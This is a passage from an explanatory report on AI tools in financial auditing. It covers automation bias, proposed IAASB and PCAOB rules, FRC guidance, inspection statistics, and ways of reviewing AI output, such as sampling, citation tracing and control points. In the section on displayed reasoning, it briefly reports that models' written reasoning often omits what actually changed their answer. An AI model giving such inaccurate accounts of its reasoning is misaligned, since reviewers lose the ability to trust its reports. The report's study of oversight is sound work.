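The rule against biased procedures could cover some misuse of AI. An auditor who responds to a fraud risk by prompting a tool to "confirm that this revenue belongs in December" has arguably designed a biased procedure. The rule helps less when she asks a neutral question and accepts an incomplete answer, because the design of her procedure does not favour management. According to the application material, tools may help auditors to be sceptical, for example by identifying unusual trends, but do not replace the need for scepticism.

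### What the IAASB proposed in 2026

The IAASB is also revising the standards on responding to risks (ISA 330), evidence (ISA 500) and analytical procedures (ISA 520). The IAASB (2026) published drafts on 5 August and asked for comments by 15 December. It aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027*, 2026), and they would take effect at least 18 months after approval. If the board approves them in December 2027, they would probably first apply to audits of 2030 accounts for companies whose financial year is the calendar year.

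The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's auditing standards board, summarises the changes. The changes below matter most for AI. Substantive procedures are tests for misstatements in the accounts, as opposed to tests of the client's controls.

| Standard | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| ISA 500 | Consider whether information is relevant and reliable | Evaluate its relevance and reliability, and obtain evidence that it is reliable |
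| ISA 330 | Perform substantive procedures on every material type of transaction, balance and disclosure, whatever the assessed risk | Remove this rule, and evaluate whether the evidence responds to the assessed risks |
| ISA 520 | Decide what difference from the expected figure is acceptable | Set that limit no higher than performance materiality, and investigate anything above it |

The change from "consider" to "evaluate" would make it harder for an auditor to justify accepting information just because of its source. She would judge its reliability by whichever of these attributes matter for the test: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. She would also need evidence of reliability, either from testing the controls over the information or from other procedures. The auditor in the timber case, who trusted the costing system because it was built for the job,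 would clearly not meet these requirements.

The drafts also treat information as audit evidence only after an auditor has applied audit procedures to it. This seems to rule out filing an AI summary as evidence with no further work, though a firm might argue that running the tool was itself the procedure. How far the change restrains automation bias will depend partly on whether firms and regulators accept that argument.

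The proposed ISA 330 could make auditors more likely to miss an AI tool's error. Suppose a tool wrongly reports no significant concerns about a client's stock, and the auditor concludes that the stock carries no risk of material misstatement. Under the current rule, she must still test the stock if the balance is material, and she may discover the mistake. The proposal would remove that rule, so she might not test the stock at all. She would have to evaluate at the end whether her evidence responds to the risks she assessed, but this would not necessarily reveal a risk she never identified. The IAASB also proposes stronger requirements in the risk assessment standard to compensate, but these still depend on the auditor noticing what the tool missed.

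The ISA 520 proposal applies once the auditor has seen a warning sign. Suppose performance materiality is $2 million, the auditor expects sales of $50 million and the client has recorded $53 million. She would have to investigate the $3 million difference and determine whether there is a misstatement. Another proposed rule would require her to consider how inconsistent results from her early analysis affect the risks she has identified. Rules like these would make it harder for auditors to notice a red flag and not follow it up, as many of the audit seniors in Li and colleagues' experiment did.

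None of the proposed requirements is specific to AI. The board considers general principles the best way to keep the standards relevant as technology changes, and has put its guidance on "technological tools" in an appendix to ISA 500. During an earlier attempt to revise the standard, however, AASB (Canada) (2023), the Canadian standard-setter, reported that auditors needed both a specific requirement on automated tools and practical guidance. That December, its board was still discussing a new requirement for auditors who use such tools to obtain evidence (AASB (Canada), 2024).

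General rules won't go out of date when the tools change, but they leave each firm to work out what "evaluate" means for a 40-page contract summary. The IAASB has also decided not to add specific documentation requirements to ISA 500, so firms may record that evaluation in quite different ways.

### Rules for US, public-sector and internal auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US-listed companies and inspects the firms that perform them. In June 2024 it adopted amendments on the use of software to analyse electronic information (technology-assisted analysis), effective for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

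The amendments address how auditors investigate items that their software flags. Auditors who use one procedure for several purposes, such as assessing risk and testing a balance, must achieve each purpose. They must also evaluate the reliability of electronic information that the client received from outside sources and passed on to them. These rules make it harder to ignore a tool's warning, but they offer less protection when the tool doesn't give a warning.

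Many public-sector auditors have the same duties as private firms, because the financial audit standards of INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, incorporate the ISAs. The Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, require internal auditors to exercise professional scepticism and use information that is relevant, reliable and sufficient.

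### The status of the FRC's guidance

The FRC has published two documents on AI in audit, both of which are guidance. The first, *AI in Audit* (2025), gives an example of AI used to test journal entries and explains how firms should document their tools. The standards require documentation, so an audit file must cover the use of an AI tool, but the firm can keep much of the information about the tool's development and operation centrally.

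The second, published on 30 March 2026, is the guidance on generative and agentic AI discussed earlier. The accompanying announcement, the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. A firm can depart from guidance and still comply with the standards, but because the FRC also inspects the firms, most will probably want a good reason to do so.

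In the announcement, the FRC also says that firms and "Responsible Individuals", the UK term for the partners who sign audit reports, are accountable for audit quality whatever tools they use. A partner can't defend an unsupported opinion by saying that the firm had certified the tool.

Holding the partner responsible for the audit makes clear who answers for an error, but it may do less to prevent one. Aghazadeh and colleagues noted that people who expect to answer for a decision tend to examine advice more critically, but in an audit the partner often sees only a summary of the work. The junior who used the tool is best placed to notice a problem but doesn't sign the report. A partner's fear of blame could also lead a team to duplicate good AI work by hand.

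Practitioners have criticised the 2026 guidance for paying too little attention to automation bias. In *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (ICAEW, 2026), Daniel Clark, who chairs the ICAEW's technology board, regrets that the material on it is "buried in just a single paragraph". The guidance also mentions the bias in its passages on training, review and oversight, but mostly to say that staff should be aware of it.

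Clark also points out that most AI in audits comes as a feature added to existing products, so firms need to know what to ask their suppliers. His colleague Ian Pay adds that the guidance often assumes a firm has its own technology and methodology specialists, whom smaller firms lack. These firms therefore have to rely on outside suppliers, so they are more affected when those suppliers withhold information.

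### Whether AI has made audits worse

Inspection results do not show that AI has made audits worse, but they are a poor test of whether it has. The FRC says that its 2026 guidance was not a response to quality deficiencies it had identified, but this is weak reassurance because the firms had not been measuring the effect of their tools. In June 2025, the FRC reviewed how the six largest UK audit firms certify automated tools, and Scottish Financial News' *FRC* quotes its finding of "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact". The firms mainly counted usage for licensing purposes.

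Firms may have started measuring AI's effect on audit quality since then, but it has become more important that they do. Board Agenda reports that the FRC announced in March 2026 that it would carry out fewer formal inspections and rely more on firms' own quality management systems. If those systems still don't measure that effect, the regulator may have little chance of detecting it.

The PCAOB publishes more detailed results. Its reports list "Part I.A" deficiencies, which are cases where inspectors believe the firm signed its opinion on the accounts, or a separate opinion on the client's controls, without sufficient appropriate audit evidence. These deficiencies don't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency. The counts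 for Deloitte, EY and KPMG in the last column are calculated from their rates.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Deficient audits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 8 of 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 6 of 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 10 of 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 9 of 27 |

EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year. The firm told CFO Dive that this was the "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI and advanced analytics. It also standardised its audit process, cut unnecessary steps, spent more on training and pay, and shifted its teams' effort to the areas that need most judgement. EY had dropped dozens of audit clients as well, which could lower the rate without any change in how its auditors work.

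EY's investment programme began in 2024 with what the firm calls "traditional AI", and it introduced generative and agentic AI only in 2026. Its 2025 results therefore can't show whether its auditors rely too much on language models, the technology that now causes most concern. Deloitte's deficiency rate was already 4% in 2020, when inspectors found two deficient audits out of 53, so a firm can achieve a rate this low without generative AI.

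All six firms improved, and BDO's rate fell by 26 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, slightly more than EY's. An explanation specific to EY would not account for the improvement at the other firms. The firms may have adopted similar technology at the same time, but they also faced the same regulator.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that the inspectors may have become more lenient. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8%, whereas the trend of earlier years pointed to 14–17%. The US government had meanwhile replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. The four firms' reports had all carried the same date a year earlier, but this time they were dated up to nine weeks apart, possibly because some firms had successfully challenged the inspectors' findings.

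The post acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. Its argument that EY's improvement wasn't luck is more convincing. It puts the odds of that happening by chance at one in 6,000, a figure its author got from an AI model and then checked. The exact odds depend on the statistical test, but going from 18 deficient audits out of 64 to three would be very unlikely by chance. The improvement could still reflect a change in which audits the PCAOB chose, since the PCAOB selects most of them for their risk.

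Archival research, which uses existing records instead of experiments, also gives a fairly favourable picture of older AI. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?*, Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) used employees' CVs to estimate how much 36 large audit firms had invested in AI. An increase of one standard deviation in investment was associated with a 5% lower likelihood of restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. However, firms that invest heavily in AI may also be better run in other ways, and the study predates auditors' use of language models. Surveys, such as Caseware's and those of European public-sector auditors, record what auditors think of AI, not how their audits turned out.

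### Why the figures cannot isolate automation bias

Automation bias can exist even while audit quality improves. The contract reviewer in the earlier illustration missed far fewer problems with a good tool than without one, even though the tool made her less careful. An inspector who compared her results before and after the firm adopted the tool would see only the improvement.

A deficiency also doesn't reveal its cause. At BDO and Grant Thornton, the most common problems in 2025 involved testing estimates and testing the data or reports used in substantive work. The second kind of deficiency can arise because an auditor trusts a system's report, runs out of time to test it, or doesn't know that she has to.

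Inspection statistics may miss some errors because inspectors work largely from the audit file. Inspectors reading the file for the December sale would have no more reason to look for the missing email than the manager had. AI could make such errors harder to find by improving the file more than the audit. EY already uses its newer tools to review the quality and consistency of audit documentation, which could reduce the number of deficiencies inspectors find even if the underlying work stayed the same.

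To isolate automation bias, inspectors would need to record, for each procedure, which tool and version the auditor used, what output she received, which source documents she opened, and whether she accepted, changed or rejected the output. They would then have to work out the right answer from the source documents, even when the file looked sound. Finally, they would need similar procedures done without the tool, to see whether auditors missed more of the same problems when the tool gave them a wrong or incomplete output.

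Current audit files only partly show how AI influenced the auditor's conclusions. In the FRC's example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the auditor records that she used it and how the output informed her further work and conclusions. From this record, an inspector could see that AI played a part, but not what the auditor would have concluded without it. A firm could find out by having some auditors record their own view before they see the AI's output, as researchers do when they measure reliance.

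Even with perfect records, inspectors would have few failures to study. They found about 20 deficient audits among the 256 they examined at the Big Four in 2025. If an AI tool had played a part in half of those, inspectors would have about ten cases, spread across four firms and several kinds of work. They would have more cases if they studied individual procedures instead of whole audits, especially if they chose some at random and included those where the auditor had correctly rejected a wrong output.

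## How to review AI output so that errors are caught

An auditor asked to check a tool's output may miss its errors even when she has everything she needs to find them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in a trial whose design they had registered in advance. Each of the 1,339 Greek schoolteachers who took part saw a pupil's exercise, a list showing which of its five parts were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed to either a colleague or an AI grader. The mark was always wrong, since the work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

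The teachers then gave their own mark. When the 5 was too harsh, their marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair one if the 5 supposedly came from a colleague, and the gap was about 0.3 points (22%) larger if it supposedly came from AI. When the 5 was too generous, its supposed source made no reliable difference.

The AI label was only part of the problem. The harsh 5 was three points off, and even teachers who thought a colleague had given it corrected only about half of that error on average. Seeing a suggested mark may have kept teachers from correcting it fully, whatever its source. But no group marked the same work without a suggestion, and some teachers may have disagreed about what it deserved.

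Marking one exercise is very different from auditing, and auditors may not defer to a strict machine as the teachers did. In *Man Versus Machine*, auditors set aside their own firm's AI evidence when it contradicted the client. But the teachers generally rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one and still accepted its harsh mistakes, which suggests that distrust is a poor substitute for checking. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Telling reviewers to be wary of AI is unlikely to be enough, so they also need specific steps to follow.

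### Forming a view before seeing the output

An auditor can write down what she expects before she opens the tool's output, and then compare the two. This mainly helps her catch omissions, because people notice a missing item more easily if they expected it. It also reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

In the garden centre case, the auditor and her senior colleague start from how the business works instead of running all 50 of the tool's preset routines without considering them, which the IAASB regards as automation bias. They dismiss the weekend routine, keep the one for entries ending in 999 or 000 because such entries would be unusual there, and add a routine of their own for the months when the centre is closed.

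If the centre posts 40 sales entries every weekend for ten months, dismissing the weekend routine saves the auditor from examining about 1,700 entries, none of which is suspicious just because it was posted at a weekend.

Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, build a review procedure on this idea. The accountant records her own estimate, then sees an AI output with links to its sources, checks its evidence and reasoning, and writes a conclusion that explains which advice she accepted and which she rejected. They haven't tested whether the procedure improves accountants' judgement. They also warn that a mistaken first estimate can itself become an anchor, so recording one could lead accountants to rely too little on the AI.

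*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to take that warning seriously. It found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

An auditor could also mistake a tool's agreement for independent evidence. Suppose she and the tool both start from even odds that a client's property is overvalued. She reads a market report and raises the odds to 3 to 1, and the tool arrives at the same figure. If the tool used unrelated evidence, the combined odds would be 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If it relied on the same market report, its agreement adds nothing and the probability stays at 75%. She should therefore record her evidence as well as her view.

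The time an auditor needs to form a view before reading the tool's output depends on the task. Listing the likely risks for a familiar client might take 20 minutes, but forming a full view of a long contract means reading it, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. A quicker option is to note a few things that ought to appear. In the hypothetical December sale, an auditor who had written "any right to return the goods?" before opening the tool's report would have had a reason to look through the correspondence.

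### Reading the source

Reading the whole source is the most direct way to catch omissions and distortions. In the FRC's example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the auditor reviews the summary and reads the minutes herself to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. She must look more closely at the cited passages if the summary conflicts with her understanding of the client or affects her risk assessment.

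The firm has already tried to limit omissions by instructing the model, in the tool's prompts, to include anything it is unsure about. An auditor who wants to change these prompts can consult a central team.

The tool may save very little time. If a year's minutes take three hours to read and the summary takes 20 minutes, an auditor who reads both spends three hours and 20 minutes instead of three hours. The FRC expects the benefit to come from better focus, and from themes across the year that she might otherwise have missed. But to save time as well, she has to read more quickly through the passages the tool didn't highlight, which are where anything it missed would be.

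The FRC explains that the firm also tolerated more deficiencies when it certified the tool because its auditors have to read the minutes. An auditor who skips the minutes is therefore relying on a tool that her firm never judged good enough to use alone.

The order of reading matters too. In the FRC's example, the auditor uses the minutes to corroborate the summary, which suggests that she reads the summary first and risks looking only for confirmation. If she read the minutes first, she could form her own view without the summary's influence, but she would lose its help in deciding where to focus. As a compromise, a team could have her read the minutes of two meetings without the summary, list what matters and then compare her list with the tool's summary.

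### Tracing citations and recomputing figures

To trace citations, a reviewer opens each source the output cites and confirms that it exists and supports the statement. This catches hallucinations quickly and would have exposed the invented references in the accounting firms' published reports. She can also catch distortions if she reads the text around the cited passage.

Good tool design makes AI output easier to review. For example, the FRC's board minutes tool cites a numbered segment for every statement. The FRC expects these citations to also make the model less likely to fabricate information.

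Internal auditors can use the same check. In *AI Output*, a blog post for the Institute of Internal Auditors' magazine, Hom (2026) says she asks for sources and opens them herself. She also verifies any figure that will go into a decision or a report, because language models can get totals, percentages and date calculations wrong. For low-stakes work, such as a summary of a team discussion, she does only a quick check.

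Search can help a reviewer find the page a figure came from, but the reviewer still has to check the exact cell in the table. When Huang, Xiao and Wang searched 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports for the sources of 18 figures, the top result was the intended page for 13 of them, and the top three results included it for all 18. Even the right page may contain last year's figure next to this year's, or the parent company's next to the group's.

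A citation can also be accurate when the source is wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of automated checks on code, results and data, warns that tracing a result to its origin shows only that the files agree. Matching a client's sales entries to its own invoices has the same weakness.

At a minute each, 60 citations take an hour, and none of that work will reveal an omission.

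### Re-performing a sample

When a tool has produced thousands of similar outputs, such as renewal dates from contracts, a reviewer can re-perform a random sample. She works out each answer from the source without looking at the tool's, and then compares them. If a share *p* of the outputs is wrong and she checks *n* of them, her chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of outputs are wrong, checking 25 gives her about a 40% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵) of finding at least one error. Checking 150 raises it to about 95%. Both figures depend on her recognising every error, which is optimistic, since the physicians in the earlier study of AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

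| Outputs checked | She recognises every error | She recognises half | She recognises 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 22% | 14% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% | 59% |
| 300 | Over 99% | 95% | 84% |

A reviewer who recognises only half of the errors needs a sample twice as large to get the same assurance as one who recognises them all. That is a good reason to work out the answer separately, because reading the tool's answer and deciding whether it looks right is probably a weaker test.

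Correcting the errors found in a sample doesn't fix those in the outputs nobody checked. If 2% of 5,000 outputs are wrong, a sample of 150 will contain about three of the 100 errors, and correcting those leaves about 97. The reviewer also needs to find out why the errors occurred, check similar outputs and decide whether the team can still use the tool for this task. Even if a sample of 150 contains no errors, the error rate could still be about 2%.

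Random checking is inefficient when errors cluster. For example, a tool might review 1,000 contracts and make errors on 15 of the 100 long ones and five of the 900 others. The overall error rate is 2%, so 25 random checks would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one error. Checking 25 long contracts instead would raise that chance to more than 98%. But a sample of long contracts would greatly overstate the tool's overall error rate, so a reviewer who wants to estimate that rate still needs some random checks.

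### When certification replaces review

In the FRC's contract example, nobody reviews how the tool classified each contract, so most of the firm's confidence comes from certification.

For this certification, the firm tests the model with each prompt separately, then tests the whole tool on contracts from different sectors, with different terminology and with many or few signs of risk. It includes deliberately ambiguous cases to see whether the model refers them to a person. Technical specialists help set the weight of each risk indicator and the threshold.

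The weakness lies in the contracts the tool doesn't select. In a hypothetical portfolio of 1,000 contracts, 50 are high-risk. The tool selects 80, including 40 of the 50, and the auditor tests all 80 perfectly. The other 920 still include ten high-risk contracts, and she learns little about those 920 from testing the sample. The firm the FRC describes trains auditors to stay alert for signs that unselected contracts are riskier than expected, but auditors may see few such signs if they never open those contracts.

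She could add a random sample of the unselected contracts, but finding rare errors this way takes a large sample. Checking 25 of the 920 would give her about a 24% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and she would have to read around 240 to raise that chance to 95%.

The firm can measure this kind of miss with much less work during certification, because it can choose contracts it already knows to be high-risk. If it runs 200 of them through the tool and the tool selects 160, the firm can estimate fairly precisely that the tool catches 80%. It can then lower the threshold, but it will have more contracts to test.

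For such a task, certification is a reasonable substitute for reviewing every classification. Auditors already choose many contract samples by risk and leave most contracts unread, so certification should be compared with that practice. Firms would still benefit from having auditors read a few unselected contracts on each audit. Even 25 would probably reveal a serious breakdown. If a tool misses a tenth of all contracts in a client's unusual format, for example, the chance of finding at least one missed contract among 25 is about 93% (1 − 0.9²⁵).

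The case for certification is weaker when the client or the tool changes. Niels van Nieuw Amerongen, a professor quoted in the Nyenrode article, notes that a tool's good results on historical data don't guarantee that it will work in new situations. Test answers can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues, who built *FinancialAuditBench*, acknowledge that they could not find and fix every problem in their synthetic audits, even after auditors reviewed them extensively.

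The FRC suggests that firms may recertify a tool after a material update, a change of use, signs of poor performance or a certain amount of time. It also describes limited deployment, in which a few teams try a tool before full certification and often still perform the ordinary procedure in full. Doing both is expensive, but it provides a direct comparison of the tool's results with an auditor's on real clients, which firms have lacked.

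### Highlighting doubtful passages

Some tools could help the reviewer by marking where errors are likely. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a field experiment in which researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested this. The participants were 140 research professionals at Accenture, according to Chakraborty (2024) in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*. They had 70 hours to write two company summaries from text that ChatGPT had produced, and could use as much or as little of it as they liked.

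One group received plain text. Another saw likely errors in orange and, below the text, a list in blue of items that were in the prompt but missing from the output. The third group saw all of this, plus purple highlighting on text that was probably correct because it matched the prompt and other information sources.

| Highlighting | Omissions detected | Extra time compared with plain text |
|---|---|---|
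| None | 17% | n/a |
| Likely errors and omissions | 54% | No statistically significant difference |
| Likely errors, omissions and correct text | 48% | 43% on one task, 61% on the other |

Highlighting likely errors and omissions tripled the share of omissions that participants caught, but they still missed nearly half of them. Participants who saw the text without highlights also missed more errors of other kinds, 31% more on one task and 10% more on the other. Marking the correct text as well added a good deal of time and had no apparent benefit.

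The results probably overstate what a real tool could do, because people helped create the highlights. A fully automated version would miss some errors and highlight some correct text. The blue list also covered only items in the prompt. An audit tool could compare its summary with the risks in the team's planning memo in the same way, but it would not find a problem missing from both the memo and the prompt.

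Participants' final texts were 60–80% identical to ChatGPT's by one measure of similarity, though they knew they could write their own. The groups also felt about equally aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Gosline takes this as a sign of overconfidence and recommends changing the process instead of relying on individuals to be careful. Accenture, which helped run the trial, has an interest in showing that companies can use AI safely.

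### Asking for a written reason, including for agreement

Many tools require the auditor to give an explanation only when she disagrees, which makes agreeing easier. The IAASB describes a tool that proposes a materiality level from the client's industry and accounts, and requires an explanation only if the auditor changes the preset benchmark or percentage. The IAASB suggests asking her to explain why the preset figures suit this client. She may know something the tool doesn't take into account, such as how the company finances itself or who owns it.

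The practice targets defaults, like the prefilled ratings that auditors in Bonner and Majors's study left unchanged. Its value depends on the question asked. The IAASB also suggests that tools which propose risks should ask "based on your understanding, do you agree?", but an auditor can answer yes in a second. A better question would require the auditor to state a fact about the client that the tool didn't supply.

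Having to justify a tool in writing can reveal that the auditor doesn't understand it. In another of the IAASB's examples, a team member borrows a spreadsheet macro from a different audit to value intangible assets. Her firm hasn't approved the macro, so she has to fill in a form explaining why it suits the purpose. While doing so, she realises she doesn't know how it calculates a value.

The IAASB offers no experimental evidence for these suggestions, but researchers have tested related prompts outside auditing. They call them cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make users think before they can continue. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI system showed its plan along with a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the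 plan's hidden assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort. Combining both sets did not help further and may have done harm. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a firm that chooses prompts based on staff preference may choose the wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the most effective prompts were often the ones users found most frustrating.

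An auditor could ask what assumptions a tool's answer on the December sale depends on. One is that the delivery date settles the matter, which would naturally lead the auditor to ask about returns. This takes a few minutes each time, which adds up. Huang, Xiao and Wang warn that mandatory checks can become ceremonial, and an auditor who has to justify agreeing with the tool 200 times in a week will probably paste the same sentence into most of the justifications. Firms should therefore require these checks only for outputs that could change a conclusion or the amount of testing.

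### Choosing a competent reviewer

Reviewers can only catch errors they can recognise. The FRC says that reviewers need the competence to identify deficiencies in the particular output. General audit and accounting knowledge is enough for some tools, but others require a specialist or someone who knows the relevant part of the client's business. A junior auditor can check whether a summary quotes a pension agreement correctly, but she may not know that pension agreements usually contain a clause that the summary doesn't mention.

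Being good with technology is a different skill from catching AI errors. In the Greek trial, the extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues urge caution because some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. Still, the trial does not support the common practice of assigning AI work to the people who most like computers.

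The garden centre auditor sought advice from someone more experienced. The IAASB also suggests more frequent in-person supervision and deeper reviews where the risk of over-reliance is high. Both use senior staff's time, which is the team's most expensive. It is cheaper to have a junior trace citations and recompute figures, and a senior colleague look for what might be missing.

### Control points in agentic systems

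An agentic system may take dozens of steps before it produces a final output. A control point is a place where the system stops so that a person can review its work so far, authorise an action or choose what it does next. The FRC says a control point might come when a certain intermediate output is ready, when the system is about to take a particular action, or after a set amount of time or activity.

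Checking an agent's work early prevents small errors from growing. If an agent extracts terms from contracts, classifies them, calculates the revenue and writes a memo, an auditor can easily check the extracted terms against the contracts. An error she finds only in the memo is harder to trace, and the agent may have to repeat every step after it. The auditor can also review the agent's plan before the work starts, and could use the questions that Ghosh and colleagues tested to do so. Such a review might show, for instance, that a plan to test revenue from contracts alone assumes that no side agreement changes their terms.

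The contract tool in the FRC's example refers a passage to the auditor when the model's confidence about whether to extract it or how to evaluate it is too low. It has no fixed control points. This saves time because the auditor sees only the doubtful cases, but it depends on the model's confidence being low when its output might be wrong. The agents in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* expressed the same confidence in right and wrong answers, and a system like that would fail to refer many of its mistakes. Adding a few control points that don't depend on the model's confidence, some of them placed at random, would partly make up for this.

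The FRC also notes that the person at a control point may have automation bias or misunderstand the task, which makes her decision another source of error. Frequent requests for approval make this more likely. An auditor who has clicked "continue" 40 times without finding a problem will probably not read the next request carefully. Three or four control points that each give the auditor a document to compare with its source seem better than dozens that only require her approval.

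### Using a second model as reviewer

Firms can also have one language model review another's work. The FRC sees value in this because models differ in their capabilities and biases, and even a model reviewing its own output can be useful if a new prompt gives it different priorities. A review by a model also costs far less than one by a human. Arno Schalck, a technology executive at the accounting group PIA, says in the Nyenrode article that AI can carry out hundreds of quality checks on a single file, sometimes more than a thousand. He considers even 90% accuracy an improvement, because staff used to skip many of these checks or merely tick them off.

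At 90% accuracy, 1,000 checks would produce 100 wrong results, and someone has to work out which they are. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* warns against judging an automated reviewer by the share of errors it catches without also knowing how often it flags sound work. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a model might flag 18 of them along with 10% of the 980 sound ones. Only about one in six of those 116 flags would point to a real error, and the auditor may start to dismiss them.

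The more serious objection is that the two models may make the same mistakes. Companies train many models on similar data, and both models may read the same incomplete folder. If neither treats an email about returns as relevant to the date of a sale, the auditor won't learn about the email from their agreement. Earlier evidence suggests that omissions are the main danger, since the models that Fox and colleagues tested detected added facts far more reliably than missing ones. But in the best case in *FinancialAuditBench*, AI review more than doubled the number of acceptable workpapers, so a second model can be well worth using.

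During certification, a firm can measure how much the two models' errors overlap by collecting the cases that the first model gets wrong and counting how many the reviewing model flags. A reviewing model that is right 95% of the time may still catch few of these errors if most of its successes are on easy cases.

Hom sometimes gives the same task to several AI tools and compares the answers. When they differ, she knows that at least one is wrong and where to look. Matching answers are more likely to be right, but the auditor still can't count them as independent pieces of evidence. Ordinary software that re-adds a table or compares two dates is often a better check on a language model than another AI tool, because it fails in different ways. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* likewise recommends pairing a model that reads the work with checks that a computer runs.

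### Reading the tool's displayed reasoning

A tool can also show the reasoning behind its answer, which the FRC suggests as a way to prevent auditors from misinterpreting the output. The FRC says the explanation may include the model's chain of thought (its written steps), with references to the information it considered. This can work well for errors of scope. For example, an auditor who sees that the tool searched only for leases is less likely to mistake its output for a summary of the whole contract.

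The reasoning an AI displays is much less reliable evidence that its answer is right. In tests by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, models' displayed reasoning often left out the hint that had changed their answer. Ghosh and colleagues cite studies in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance, and sometimes increased it by making users more confident in the system. People seem to take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content.

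Besides checking the claims in the model's reasoning, the reviewer can look for documents that the reasoning doesn't mention. She can also ask the model what it assumed and what it is unsure about, as Hom does. The answers may give her more to check, but they may be incomplete for the same reason as the original explanation.

A log kept by ordinary software is more dependable than the model's own account of what it did, because the log records which files the system opened and what it produced at each step. On the December sale, the auditor could see from such a log that the tool never opened the email about returns. If the log shows that the tool did open the email, she still doesn't know whether it affected the answer, and she would have to read the email herself.

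## Loss of skill, and what training can do

Most ways of reviewing AI output depend on the auditor knowing what the output should contain. Auditors have usually learned this by doing routine work in their first years, but firms are now giving some of that work to AI tools. An auditor who joins a firm today may therefore, by her fifth year, be reviewing work she never learned to do.

### How routine work teaches auditors to doubt

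A junior auditor who compares 600 sales invoices with delivery notes will find almost nothing wrong, but she will learn what an ordinary sale looks like. She will also learn that some mismatches have a routine explanation, such as a split delivery, and that others are ones nobody at the client can explain. Years later, as a reviewer, she may sense that something is odd before she can say why.

If a tool screens the invoices first and sends an auditor only the 30 it flags, she will see more unusual invoices per hour and may learn some things faster. But she will have few ordinary invoices to compare them with, and she will see none of the problems the tool misses. Her idea of what is suspicious will come largely from the tool, so she will be a poor check on it.

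*AI Use in Auditing*, by Seethamraju and Hecimovic, cites a 2023 study by Samiolo and colleagues that describes the same difficulty. When firms automate low-value tasks, early-career auditors lose chances to deliberate and reflect, yet they need experience with those tasks to use AI well on more demanding ones.

Any loss of skill would take years to appear. Many of the managers who review AI output today once did the routine work by hand, so good inspection results in 2025 are a poor guide to how reviewers will perform in 2031. The FRC lists the erosion of human knowledge and expertise as an organisational risk of AI, but excludes it from its guidance, which covers only risks to the quality of the audits in which a firm uses the tool.

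Automation does not necessarily mean fewer auditors. According to a study summarised on the website AI + Fraud, audit offices employ 4.3% more people on average after adopting AI, their work shifts towards technical and analytical roles, and audit quality improves. These findings do not show how people in the new roles will learn what auditors used to learn from routine work.

### The theory of technology dominance

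Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998. It tries to explain when professionals rely on intelligent decision aids (software that guides or recommends their judgements) and what happens to their expertise if they do. Seethamraju and Hecimovic summarise its predictions about reliance, which the table below pairs with invented examples.

| Factor | Predicted effect on reliance | Example |
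|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the task | Lower | A partner who has audited banks for 20 years questions a tool's loan-loss figure |
| Complexity of the task | Higher | A junior accepts the tool's treatment of a contract with many linked promises |
| Familiarity with the tool | Higher | A senior stops checking a tool she has used on six audits |
| Match between the tool's way of reasoning and the user's | Higher | An auditor trusts a tool that works through risks in the order she would |

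The theory predicts that reliance leads to deskilling. Auditors can lose knowledge they no longer use, and newcomers may never acquire what earlier auditors learned through experience. Combined with the first row of the table, this creates a loop in which inexperienced auditors rely on the tool more, learn less from the task as a result, and so keep relying on the tool.

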